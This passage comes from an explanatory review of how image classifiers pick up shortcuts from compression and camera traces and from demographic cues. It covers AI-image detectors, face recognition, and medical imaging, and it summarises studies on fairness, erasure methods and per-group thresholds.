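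This is good evidence that such correlations can cause the sensitivity. It is less clear how much of the sensitivity in ordinary networks they cause, because even p = 10% gives a V of 0.1, about twice the natural value in ImageNet-1k, and weak correlations caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. At p = 0, the probes did worse than on a network trained on the original images. That might be because the natural correlation was gone, but recompressing images at random could also have taught the network to ignore compression.

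A second experiment examined natural correlations between a photograph's topic and its camera settings. About 40 million images in a version of LAION, the web collection, still have Exif tags. The researchers sorted the captions of these images into 6,238 topics and found that camera settings differ between topics. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. The V between topic and camera settings was 0.255 in a random sample, and selective sampling raised it to 0.396 in one subset and lowered it to 0.166 in another. These values combine four properties of the camera, so they are not comparable with the ImageNet figures. In networks trained on the subset with the strongest correlation, camera type consistently interfered more with finding the matching photograph in PairCams.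 Training on the subset with the weakest correlation tended to reduce the interference and gave the best object recognition. Weakening a natural correlation therefore seems to help, although the probes gave less conclusive results.

### Removing one trace and others with it

Stojnić and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to alter the training images at random by changing their colours, blurring them or turning them grey, which disturbs the fine detail that carries the traces. The other was to add a linear layer to a finished encoder. Training this layer alternates between two steps. In one, a probe learns to identify the JPEG setting from the layer's output. In the other, the layer changes so that the probe's answers become as uncertain as possible, while the output stays close to the original features. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k:

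| | No remedy | Altered images | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting identified (guessing: 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing identified (guessing: 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer identified (guessing: 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Accuracy gap from JPEG, in points | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Accuracy gap from resizing, in points | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
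| Object recognition accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Each accuracy gap is the difference between accuracy when only the correct class shares the test image's trace and accuracy when only the wrong classes do. With both remedies, the gaps almost disappeared, even though the probes could still find the traces. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Altering the training images also raised accuracy on unusual pictures, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The researchers attribute such gains to weaker reliance on traces. However, a network trained on blurred and grey images may also learn to depend more on shapes, which would help with sketches even if its reliance on traces stayed the same.

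The added layer learned only from JPEG settings, but it also reduced the influence of resizing and camera type. Stojnić and colleagues point out that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result, in which correcting for the background made errors from a mismatched object more common, and vice versa. The results may differ because JPEG, resizing and sharpening all alter fine pixel detail, so making a network less sensitive to such detail reduces the influence of all three. A city background and a fire hydrant have much less in common, so a network can ignore one while still using the other.

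The two experiments are also hard to compare. The spurious features in UrbanCars were much more strongly correlated with the label than traces are in ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues also did not test whether a network that ignores traces relies more on backgrounds. Both results can therefore be right, but they don't establish a general rule for what happens when engineers remove a shortcut.

### Detectors of AI-generated images

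Compression, resizing and camera traces are only weakly associated with the classes in ordinary photograph collections, but the association has been far stronger in collections for training detectors of AI-generated images. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, surveyed six of these collections. In all six, the real photographs had mostly been JPEG-compressed, while the generated images were PNG files, which store pixels without loss. A detector could score well on such a collection just by recognising JPEG compression.

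The researchers tested detectors trained on GenImage, a large collection of ImageNet photographs and images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated images, even at a quality of 95, the detectors labelled many more of them as real. This result alone did not prove that the detectors relied on file format, because compression might have erased the marks that a generator leaves.

Real photographs contain no generator marks for compression to erase. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney correctly labelled 80.5% of uncompressed face photographs as real. JPEG compression raised this to 94.8% at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. The detector therefore treated compression as evidence that an image was real. Compression was not its only cue, since it also labelled most of the uncompressed photographs correctly.

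Detectors also used image size as a shortcut. Each generator produces images of one fixed size, while photographs vary in size, so resizing them all to the network's input size leaves different traces in generated images and photographs. Detectors made more mistakes on real photographs that were close in size to the generated images they were trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on real and generated images with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Average accuracy across all eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a transformer, although the training set had shrunk from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Matching the compression alone had helped only slightly with unfamiliar generators, so most of the gain seems to come from matching the sizes and the cropping that went with it. Matching compression mainly made the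 detectors more robust, raising average accuracy on images compressed at quality 95 from 53.9% to 67.2%.

Some detectors are also fragile because the genuine marks of a generator are themselves faint pixel patterns. In *CO-SPY*, Cheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that two detectors based on such patterns lost about 17 points of accuracy under JPEG compression at qualities of 75 to 95. Two detectors based on the content of the picture lost only about 2 points, but they were close to chance accuracy on images from the latest generators.

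#### Ignoring evidence that an image is real

Matching file formats requires knowing how each image was compressed in the past, which the file extension may not show. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) describes two detectors trained partly on photographs that the collection's makers had compressed with WEBP, another lossy format, and then saved as PNG files. The detectors learned to treat WEBP traces as a sign of a real photograph, so compressing a generated image with WEBP helped it pass as real.

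Rajan and Lee's remedy does not require anyone to identify the trace. They retrained only the detector's last layer, setting any negative weight to zero after each update. In these detectors, the features entering that layer are never negative, so a feature with a negative weight can only make an image look more real. With no negative weights, the detector could use only evidence that an image was generated.

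Rajan and Lee measured performance with average precision, which is 100 if the detector ranks every generated image above every real one. For images from FLUX, a newer generator, one detector's score rose from 57.3 to 99.3; random ranking would score about 33. These test images had no compression, so WEBP traces cannot explain the gain. Rajan and Lee suggest that the detector had learned to treat certain fine details as signs of a real photograph because the older generator in its training data could not reproduce them, while FLUX can. Ignoring such signs also helped with real photographs that someone had partly repainted with AI. With the least repainting, the same detector's score rose from 6.1, barely above chance, to 97.5.

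The method cannot remove a spurious feature that the detector treats as evidence that an image is fake. After retraining, the detector was still more likely to classify a real photograph as generated if the photograph had been enlarged.

#### Detectors with no training on the biased collection

Some newer methods don't train a detector. They score each image with an existing model, for example by how well an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it) can reproduce it, assuming that generated images are easier to rebuild. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026) tested such scores on 800 real and 700 generated images from GenImage, measuring how often a score ranked a random generated image above a random real one.

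One version of the reconstruction score appeared to improve under heavy compression, from 74.0% to 76.2%, which makes little sense. Zhou and Wang suspected that the difference in file formats was responsible, so they repeated the test after first re-encoding every image as a JPEG with quality 95. The improvement shrank by half, and almost all of what remained came from one generator, BigGAN. On images without heavy compression, re-encoding changed the overall results by at most one percentage point. This is much less than the work of Grommelt and colleagues might suggest, probably because the scores were not trained on GenImage and so could not have learned from it to associate JPEG with "real".

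Other problems remained after the correction. A second score is based on the assumption that added noise changes the features of real images less than those of generated ones. At one noise level, it ranked images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 correctly only 40.0% of the time and images from a related generator 43.6% of the time, both worse than guessing. With less noise, it did better than guessing on every generator. Because the differences between generators remained after the correction, they do not come from the file formats in the collection. Each generator contributed only 100 images, so small differences mean little.

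Re-encoding also does not fully equalise the images. Grommelt and colleagues note that a second round of JPEG compression changes an image again, so photographs compressed twice can still differ from generated images compressed once.

### Unequal damage from compression

None of these studies of traces compared groups of people. Even if a classifier uses no shortcut, compression can affect groups unequally by destroying more of the useful information in some people's images.

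Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, measured this for face verification, in which a network decides whether two photographs show the same person. They compressed the test photographs and compared accuracy by skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from lightest to darkest. Both photographs in a pair showed people of the same skin type. The last column is for a network that had also trained on images of quality 5:

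| Skin type | Original images | Quality 15 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, after training on such images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 86.9% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 68.5% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 86.1% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 67.3% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 94.9% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 77.0% |
| 6 | 94.8% | 86.6% | 61.8% | 77.7% |

Accuracy for the two darkest skin types was slightly above the average of the other four on the original images, but clearly the lowest at quality 5. The paper's headline figure of 34.55% is the total loss for type 5, not the difference between groups. Type 1 lost 20 points, so type 5 lost about 14 points more.

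Training on compressed images helped every group but did not make the results more equal overall. Across all the facial features in the study, which also included hair, eyes, nose and lips, the standard deviation of accuracy fell only from 3.85 to 3.81 points. Keeping the full colour information by avoiding chroma subsampling did more to make the results equal. In every category, the network mistook two different people for the same person less often, and this error rate varied less between categories.

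Quality 5 is extremely low. Yucer and colleagues found no noticeable effect at quality 95, and most ImageNet photographs have a quality of about 96. The disparity is therefore a concern for heavily compressed images, such as those from a poor video link, but not for typical web photographs.

Neural compression uses trained networks instead of JPEG's fixed steps and can produce smaller files. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine such models on faces, at rates that went below 0.1 bits per pixel. At that rate, a 256-by-256-pixel picture takes up about 820 bytes. As the files got smaller, the faces of people labelled African became lighter, while other groups' faces changed less.

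The standard measures of image quality did not reveal this. Two of them gave nearly identical results for every racial group, probably because they average differences over the whole picture, and a shift in skin tone barely changes the average. The researchers instead trained a classifier to identify skin type and compared its accuracy between groups after compression. This classifier introduced its own bias, because its error rates on blurred images differed with skin colour, but human annotators confirmed that compression had changed the skin type in some images. A racially balanced training set reduced the bias from compression only in some cases. The bias also depended on the model's design. The diffusion models severely lightened African faces, while the one model trained with a generative adversarial network did not show this bias.

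### Reconstructed medical images

Hospitals increasingly use AI to clean up noisy scans, which allows lower radiation doses and faster imaging. These reconstruction models fill in missing detail from patterns in their training data, so they could in principle work less well for some patients than for others. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) added realistic noise to chest X-rays and cleaned them up with three reconstruction models. They then passed the results to a diagnostic network used to detect 12 conditions.

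Average diagnostic performance changed by about 1%. The researchers measured unfairness as the larger of two gaps between groups, the gap in false negative rates and the gap in false positive rates. On the original images, this averaged 5 percentage points for sex, 17 for age and 7 for race. Reconstruction significantly changed the gap between the sexes in 8 of the 36 combinations of model and condition, and widened it in all 8. It significantly changed the age gap in 12 combinations, widening it in 4. Chance alone would produce about 2 significant results in 36, so the effect on the gap between the sexes is probably real.

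The effect was usually small. Across all the tests, including some on brain scans, the median increase in the gap between the sexes was 24%, which would turn a gap of 5 points into one of 6.2. A few changes were as large as 5 points. No changes for race were significant, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a real effect. Retraining the reconstruction models for fairness cut the median increase for sex to between 8% and 11%. The diagnostic network was still responsible for most of the bias, and Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend addressing that network first.

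### Cheaper cameras

Networks can detect the camera, so they may treat poorer people worse if those people use cheaper cameras. This is plausible but so far a conjecture, because Ramos and colleagues and Stojnić and colleagues recorded nothing about the people who took or appeared in the photographs.

A camera trace can create a gap between groups in this way only if the groups use different cameras, the trace is associated with the label in the training data, and the classifier relies on it. Suppose a skin clinic photographs most of its cancers with a specialist camera, while most of its phone pictures come from people with harmless moles. A classifier might learn to treat phone traces as a sign that a mole is harmless. It would then miss more cancers among patients who live too far away to visit the clinic and can only send phone pictures. Something similar could happen with X-ray settings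 that vary with a patient's race.

The ordinary ResNet-50's small accuracy gaps suggest that such effects would be modest for networks trained on varied web photographs. They could be much larger for a medical classifier trained on images from two or three hospitals, where a single camera may have taken most of the images of a disease. Researchers could test this by photographing the same patients' skin with both kinds of camera, as in PairCams, and comparing the classifier's false negative rates on the two sets of photographs.

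## Race, sex and other demographic cues in photographs and medical images

A photograph or an X-ray can contain information about a person's race, sex or age regardless of which camera or scanner produced it, whereas a camera trace depends on the device. A classifier's internal features contain demographic encoding if a probe can predict people's demographic group from them.

A classifier can encode demographic information without using it. Suppose a network detects broken wrists on X-rays. A probe might tell men from women using the network's features, because men's bones are larger on average, even if the "fracture" logit depends only on cracks in the bone. Showing that the classifier relies on demographic information takes further evidence, such as a prediction that changes when that information is altered or removed.

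Reliance is also different from harm. If few women in the training data had fractures, the network might learn to lower the logit for female wrists and then miss a larger share of fractures in women than in men, creating a gap in false negative rates. A gap can also arise even if the network doesn't rely on group membership, for example when heavy compression destroys more of the useful detail in photographs of people with darker skin. Many disagreements in this field arise because researchers measure one of encoding, reliance or harm and draw conclusions about another.

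### Basketball players in ImageNet

An early case of apparent reliance on race concerns ImageNet's "basketball" class. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, looked for the images that a ResNet-101 treated as most and least typical of the class. They altered each image in small steps that pushed the network towards a different label. If the network still gave the right label after ten steps, they counted the image as a prototype. If one step was enough to change the label, they counted it as a criticism. They then recorded who appeared in the pictures:

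| Basketball images | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

These percentages describe two small extremes of the class, so they do not give the network's error rate for either group. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) incorrectly repeated them as shares of all the images that the network classified as basketball or misclassified. Stock and Cisse did not report how many images they inspected. The figures of 78% and 44% would fit as few as nine prototypes, seven of them with a Black person and four with a white person.

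The table alone cannot show that the network relies on skin colour, because photographs of professional games may include more Black players and also more jerseys and clearer views of the ball. Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was the players' skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. This is better evidence that the network relies on skin colour, but the researchers chose the pairs themselves, and photographs of two different people always differ in other ways.

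The network could learn this from a class with nearly equal numbers of both groups if Black people appear more often in basketball images than in the other classes, as Stock and Cisse suggest. If a Black person appeared in 53% of basketball images but only 5% of the rest, seeing a Black person would multiply the odds of "basketball" by 10.6, however well balanced the class was. To remove the correlation, the engineers would have to make the frequency similar across classes. Stock and Cisse did not test this explanation, but they found a similar pattern in photographs of Asian people dressed in red, which the network often labelled "ping-pong ball".

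The network made its mistakes on photographs of white players, but the association repeats a stereotype about Black people. An auditor who compared only error rates might miss this harm and conclude that the network favoured Black players.

### Gender cues outside the person

*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested how much information about gender remains in a photograph when the person is hidden. It used two large photograph collections, COCO and OpenImages, with "male" and "female" labels that came from image captions or annotators' impressions. The labels therefore record gender as other people perceived it, in only two categories.

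The researchers covered parts of every photograph and trained a new network on each version to predict the label. They measured performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a random image from one group a higher score than a random image from the other. Guessing gives 50%. These are the results for COCO:

| What the network could see | AUC |
|---|---|
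| The whole photograph | 93.4% |
| The person on a black background | 92.7% |
| The person's silhouette only | 74.8% |
| The background, with the silhouette blacked out | 79.6% |
| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The rectangle's size and position only | 58.0% |
| The average colour of the photograph | 58.0% |

A classifier still reached an AUC of 70.8% with a rectangle over the person, so much of the information lies outside the body. Some of it comes from objects, as a simple classifier given only a list of the object types in each picture reached 75.4%. Skateboards, ties and snowboards pointed towards "male", and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears towards "female". Average colour was also informative, perhaps because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields while many photographs of women are close-ups.

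The evidence about backgrounds is weaker for OpenImages. When a rectangle covered the person, the AUC was about 63%, but the rectangle's size and position alone gave 60% to 62%. Most of the information left after covering the person may therefore come from how large the person appears, and little from the scene.

These results show that networks can find gender cues when researchers train them to. A network trained to recognise skateboards might still ignore the rider's gender completely. Meister and colleagues state that the presence of a cue does not show that it causes harm.

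### Why deleting the cue is difficult

One proposed remedy, called fairness through blindness, is to remove the demographic information so that the classifier cannot use it. The rectangle test shows that hiding the person does not remove all of it. Going further would mean also removing the skateboards and handbags, which an object classifier has to recognise.

Meister and colleagues also examined an existing method in which one network erases pixels to make gender harder for another network to predict. They found that 76.8% of the erased pixels came from the background, but background also makes up most of a photograph. If people fill about 15% of a typical picture, the researchers' figures imply that the method erased people at a higher rate than background, removing roughly 35% of the pixels showing people and 20% of the others.

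A classifier may not need every demographic cue removed to stop relying on them. In Stojnić and colleagues' compression experiments, probes could still detect the traces even when their effect on object recognition had almost disappeared. The same could be true of gender cues, but confirming it would require testing the classifier on its actual task. Meister and colleagues recommend accepting that the cues exist, comparing performance between groups, and using training methods that take the groups into account.

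### Race in X-rays and other scans

Radiologists generally believe they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) tested whether neural networks can. They treated race as a social category and used patients' self-reported race. They trained networks on chest X-rays from three large American collections, tested each network on collections it had not been trained on, and then did the same with other kinds of scan. On images from new sources, the AUC was 91% to 99% for X-rays, 87% to 96% for chest CT scans and 81% for mammograms.

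The researchers then tested whether known differences between patients could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 55%, and the diagnoses in the records gave 52% to 61%. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body type reached 65%, far below the more than 95% reached by networks given the images. For mammograms, breast density and age together gave 61%.

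Researchers also could not locate the cue by removing parts of the image. Networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 95% after the researchers removed the information about bone density. In most cases, networks did nearly as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole. They did well on images with only fine texture or only coarse shapes, and slightly better than guessing on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Any method for removing racial information from an X-ray would therefore have to address the whole image.

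These tests are strong evidence that the images encode race, but they don't establish where the cue comes from. They rule out the recorded variables as a full explanation, but some differences in how hospitals take and process images could still contribute. Gichoya and colleagues point out that networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. They also presume, without having measured it, that two of the hospitals imaged all patients in the same way.

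*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports a different result for heart ultrasound videos. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, and these predictions generalized to another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize well. The researchers concluded that their networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between groups in large populations. The X-ray and ultrasound results could both be right, since the two types of scan contain different information, but success with one type does not extend to all of them.

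Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured how often chest X-ray classifiers underdiagnosed patients, meaning that they labelled ill patients as healthy. This error could leave patients without treatment. The classifiers made it more often for patients who were female, young, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the American public programme for people with low incomes.

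Together, the two findings do not show that classifiers miss disease in Black patients because they recognise race. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict race but did not test whether disease classifiers use it, and the study of underdiagnosis measured errors without testing what caused them.

### Testing whether a disease classifier uses the cue

A simple test would compare a classifier's errors between old and young patients and blame age for any difference. However, age really does affect the risk of many diseases, so a classifier may have good reasons to treat the groups differently. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a method that allows for this. It works as follows:

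1. Train a network to do two tasks with the same internal features, predicting the disease and predicting an attribute such as age.
2. Train more versions in which the second task has a different influence on the shared features, so that some versions encode age strongly and others weakly.
3. In each version, measure how much age information the features contain and how large the group gap in disease prediction is.
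4. Check whether the gap changes along with the encoding.

Suppose a probe can estimate age from the features of four versions of a network to within 4, 7, 10 and 13 years, respectively. If the gap in false negative rates between age groups is 12, 9, 6 and 3 percentage points in those versions, the network probably uses age as a shortcut. If the gap is about 9 points in all four, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as disease that is harder to see in one group. Brown and colleagues applied this test to X-rays and skin images and found cases in which a shortcut did not cause the unfairness.

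The method requires access to the training process, so an outside auditor could not use it on a finished product. It also assumes that changing the influence of the second task mainly changes the demographic information in the features. If that change also makes the features worse at showing disease, the gap could change for that reason.

#### Brain scans with a deliberate imbalance

Researchers can test this more directly by creating a correlation between demographic group and disease in the training data. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that networks could tell race and sex from three-dimensional brain scans. They then trained networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on sets in which most patients with the disease belonged to one group and most healthy people to the other, and tested them on images with the opposite pattern.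 On the combinations of group and diagnosis that had been rare in training, these networks generally did worse than networks trained and tested on similar mixtures.

For sex, the researchers also compared heat maps of the brain regions that influenced each network. The regions that became more important after the imbalanced training tended to be those a network used to predict sex. With one of the two network designs, the rank correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 in two experiments. The evidence for race was weaker, with correlations of 0.32 for one design and 0.08 for the other. The data for the race experiment included only 85 Black people, too few to create as strong an imbalance.

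These results weaken the assumption that a cue doctors cannot see is harmless. Networks can learn to use such a cue when it predicts the diagnosis in the training data. The experiment does not show how often this happens in ordinary datasets, where the correlation is usually weaker.

### Shortcuts and real biology

Researchers often test how much a network relies on demographic information by erasing that information from its features and measuring how much worse its disease predictions become. Each image's features can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Subtracting the average point for younger people from the average point for older people gives a direction associated with age. The researchers remove each image's position along that direction, then train a new, simple disease classifier on the remaining information.

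A glaucoma classifier could lose accuracy after age is erased for two reasons. Glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, so the classifier might have used a shortcut and treated older-looking eyes as more likely to be ill. But glaucoma and ageing both change the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve enters the eye, so erasing age might also erase a genuine sign of disease.

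Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations by testing 12 combinations of six networks and several collections of eye photographs and chest X-rays. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUC for disease in all 12, by 0.8 to 9.0 percentage points. Sharma then paired each ill patient with a healthy patient of similar age and, where there were enough patients, of the same sex, so that age and sex barely predicted who was ill. In these pairs, erasing age should still lower accuracy if the disease itself looks like ageing, but not if the classifier used age only because it was correlated with the diagnosis.

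Erasing any two directions can remove some useful information, so Sharma also shuffled ages and sexes between patients, measured the resulting loss, and subtracted it. Repeating the procedure with 20 sets of pairs reduced the influence of chance matches. The remaining loss never exceeded 0.5 percentage points, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. In one collection of eye photographs, a loss of 9 points disappeared. Sharma concludes that a demographic shortcut is the best explanation in every case.

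In four of the combinations, a small loss remained after matching patients by age, until Sharma also matched them by sex. Matching on age alone would have led Sharma to attribute that loss to real biology instead of the classifier's use of sex as a shortcut.

The results do not rule out a moderate biological overlap. To check the test, Sharma shifted the features of ill patients toward older age. A shift of half a standard deviation produced a remaining loss of only 0.7 points on the eye photographs, and a smaller shift produced a loss of 0.4 points, which is below the limit of detection. The new classifier could apparently recover much of the erased information from related features. The collection with the 9-point loss also had only 79 pairs, too few to match by sex.

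The study also gives good reason not to judge how much a classifier relies on an attribute by how well its features encode that attribute. In the same collection, a probe explained 65% of the variation in age from one network's features and 34% from another's. Yet erasing age information lowered the first network's performance by 5.7 points and the second's by 9.0. How much a classifier uses age seems to depend more on how strongly age predicts the label in its training data than on how much age information its features contain.

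When Sharma further trained part of one network on the small collection, its AUC stayed at about 83%, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Healthy older people would therefore be more likely to get false alarms, although Sharma did not count these by group.

### What erasing demographics does to errors

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, trained disease classifiers on features from pretrained X-ray encoders, with and without erasing age, sex and race from those features. Patients under 40 were underdiagnosed more often than the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with the BiomedCLIP encoder and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The AUC for disease fell by about 2 points with BiomedCLIP and 1 point with RAD-DINO.

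These results are evidence that demographic information contributed to the age gap, but they do not support the same conclusion for race. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With RAD-DINO, it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. Erasure also did not help every age group. With BiomedCLIP, patients aged 80 or over went from a slightly lower underdiagnosis rate than the largest group to a slightly higher one.

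The method reduced harm but did not fully remove information about the attributes from the features. It is designed to stop any classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features from identifying the attributes, but a small neural network could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's features with an AUC of 99.4%. Detecting sex after such a treatment therefore does not show that the treatment failed, and a probe may miss information that remains because it is too weak to detect it.

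Askari and Golnari mainly studied privacy. Someone with access to a classifier can sometimes work out whether it was trained on a particular patient's images. In all 72 tests on one X-ray collection, they found practically no relationship between this risk and how strongly the classifier's features encode a patient's age, sex or race. Erasing demographic information did not reduce the risk either. These results weaken the case for a single remedy that improves both fairness and privacy, but they do not undermine the link between age information and unequal errors.

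#### When age is useful

Forcing a classifier to ignore age altogether can discard useful medical information and may fail when the patient population changes. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* that X-ray classifiers trained in the usual way missed more disease in younger patients and raised more false alarms in older ones. For an enlarged heart, the odds of a positive prediction changed by about 32% with each decade of age, even among patients with the same true label.

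A method that penalised the network for encoding age reduced this to 22% when the training and test patients had similar ages. When the researchers trained on mostly young patients and tested on mostly old ones, the figure returned to 32%. Their own method discourages only a steady rise or fall in the network's errors with age, so the network can still use age in more complicated ways. It reduced the figure to 18% and 23% in the same two tests, with little loss of overall performance.

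Balancing the training set may also help, but whether it does seems to depend on the attribute. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) used training sets with controlled proportions of men and women and of different age groups. Accuracy gaps between men and women came mainly from imbalance in the data, but results were most accurate for younger patients whatever the age mix. Collecting more images of older patients might therefore help less than expected, perhaps because skin cancer is harder to recognise on older skin.

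### One threshold for every group

A gap between groups may also arise after the network has computed its scores, when someone chooses the threshold above which a patient counts as ill. The network can rank patients equally well within two groups and still have different error rates for them at the same threshold.

The invented counts below are for two groups, each with 100 ill and 100 healthy people. Every score in group B is 10 points lower than the corresponding score in group A.

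| Score | A: ill | A: healthy | B: ill | B: healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 40 |

Within each group, a random ill person scores higher than a random healthy person 84% of the time, counting a tie as half. The classifier therefore separates ill from healthy people equally well in both groups. But if everyone with a score of 50 or more counts as ill, it misses 15 ill people in group A and 30 in group B, and raises 30 false alarms in group A and 15 in group B. Lowering the threshold to 40 for group B alone would give both groups the same error rates without retraining.

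Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether real classifiers follow this pattern. They trained 117 chest X-ray classifiers, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings, and gave each a single threshold. At each of the two American hospitals that had recorded patients' race, they found no statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups for any classifier. False positive rates, however, differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 unaffected X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

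A group with fewer false alarms can also have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier raised false alarms on 13% of unaffected X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 28% of those from white patients. It found the disease in 50% of affected X-rays from Hispanic or Latino patients and 70% of those from white patients. An audit that reported only false positives would have missed this difference in detection. However, the evidence on missed disease is less certain than that on false alarms, because no race difference in detection rates was significant at either hospital.

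This study suggests that a classifier with unequal error rates is not necessarily worse at recognising disease in one group. It also casts doubt on some ways of fixing the gap in error rates, since pretraining the encoder on equal numbers of X-rays from each race did not reduce it. The gap was about as large with an untrained encoder with random weights.

#### Why equal ranking does not rule out a shortcut

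The classifiers may have ranked some groups less accurately than others, even though no difference in AUC was significant. At the first hospital, the median difference was 6.0 percentage points, but a difference typically had to exceed 8.2 points to be significant, even before correction for the number of tests. Lotfinia and colleagues also checked their method by adding random noise to one group's scores. When the noise was half as large as the normal spread of scores, the method detected the difference only 25% of the time.

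A threshold explanation and a shortcut explanation can both be true. If a classifier recognised members of group B and subtracted 10 points from each of their scores, it would produce exactly the table above. The subtraction is the same for ill and healthy members, so it doesn't change their ranking within the group. Comparing AUC within groups therefore cannot detect this kind of shortcut.

Such a shortcut could even make the classifier more accurate on average. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B are ill in the training data. The log-odds of illness then differ by ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90), or 0.81. A classifier that recognised the groups and fitted the data well would lower the logit of everyone in group B by about that amount. Even if its scores were well calibrated, at a shared threshold it would miss a larger share of the ill people in group B than in group A.

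The random encoder does not rule this out either, because Lotfinia and colleagues trained the final part of every classifier on the same labelled X-rays, and that part could have learned any link between race and disease in the labels. Differences in equipment, image quality or disease severity could also change one group's scores. The researchers acknowledge that a significant gap does not show what caused it.

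Separate thresholds by race are simple to calculate, but Lotfinia and colleagues did not test them. A hospital would need to know each patient's race, decide what to do when the record is missing or the patient belongs to several groups, and check whether regulators allow such thresholds. One alternative is to set the threshold by a property of the image. Hospitals usually take a chest X-ray from back to front if the patient can stand, and from front to back if not. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter (2024) reduced a gap in underdiagnosis between race groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

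That result suggests that some apparent differences between races come from how staff take the images, but this is unlikely to explain all of them. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients imaged at the same hospital and in the same view, the race gap in false positives was still significant for 102 of the 117 classifiers.

### Fairness at one hospital and another

A correction that makes a classifier fair at one hospital may fail at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined classifiers for X-rays, skin images and eye images, using data that included six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, classifiers that researchers had corrected to be fair on data from the original source were not consistently fair on new collections.

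The two-group example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the first hospital lowers group B's threshold to 40, which makes the error rates equal. A second hospital uses different equipment, and group B's scores there are as high as group A's. The lower threshold then creates a gap in the opposite direction. The classifier raises false alarms for 60 of group B's 100 healthy people, compared with 30 in group A, and misses 5 ill people in group B, compared with 15 in group A.

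Gaps between demographic groups vary between real hospitals. At the first hospital in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, Hispanic or Latino patients had the lowest false positive rate for 89 of the 117 classifiers. At the second, Black patients had the lowest rate for 68. This difference may arise partly because the second hospital's data had no separate Hispanic or Latino group. Askari and Golnari also found different gaps between age groups in two X-ray collections and chose not to combine them. For skin images, Raumanns and colleagues found that the pattern of gaps changed on photographs from other sources.

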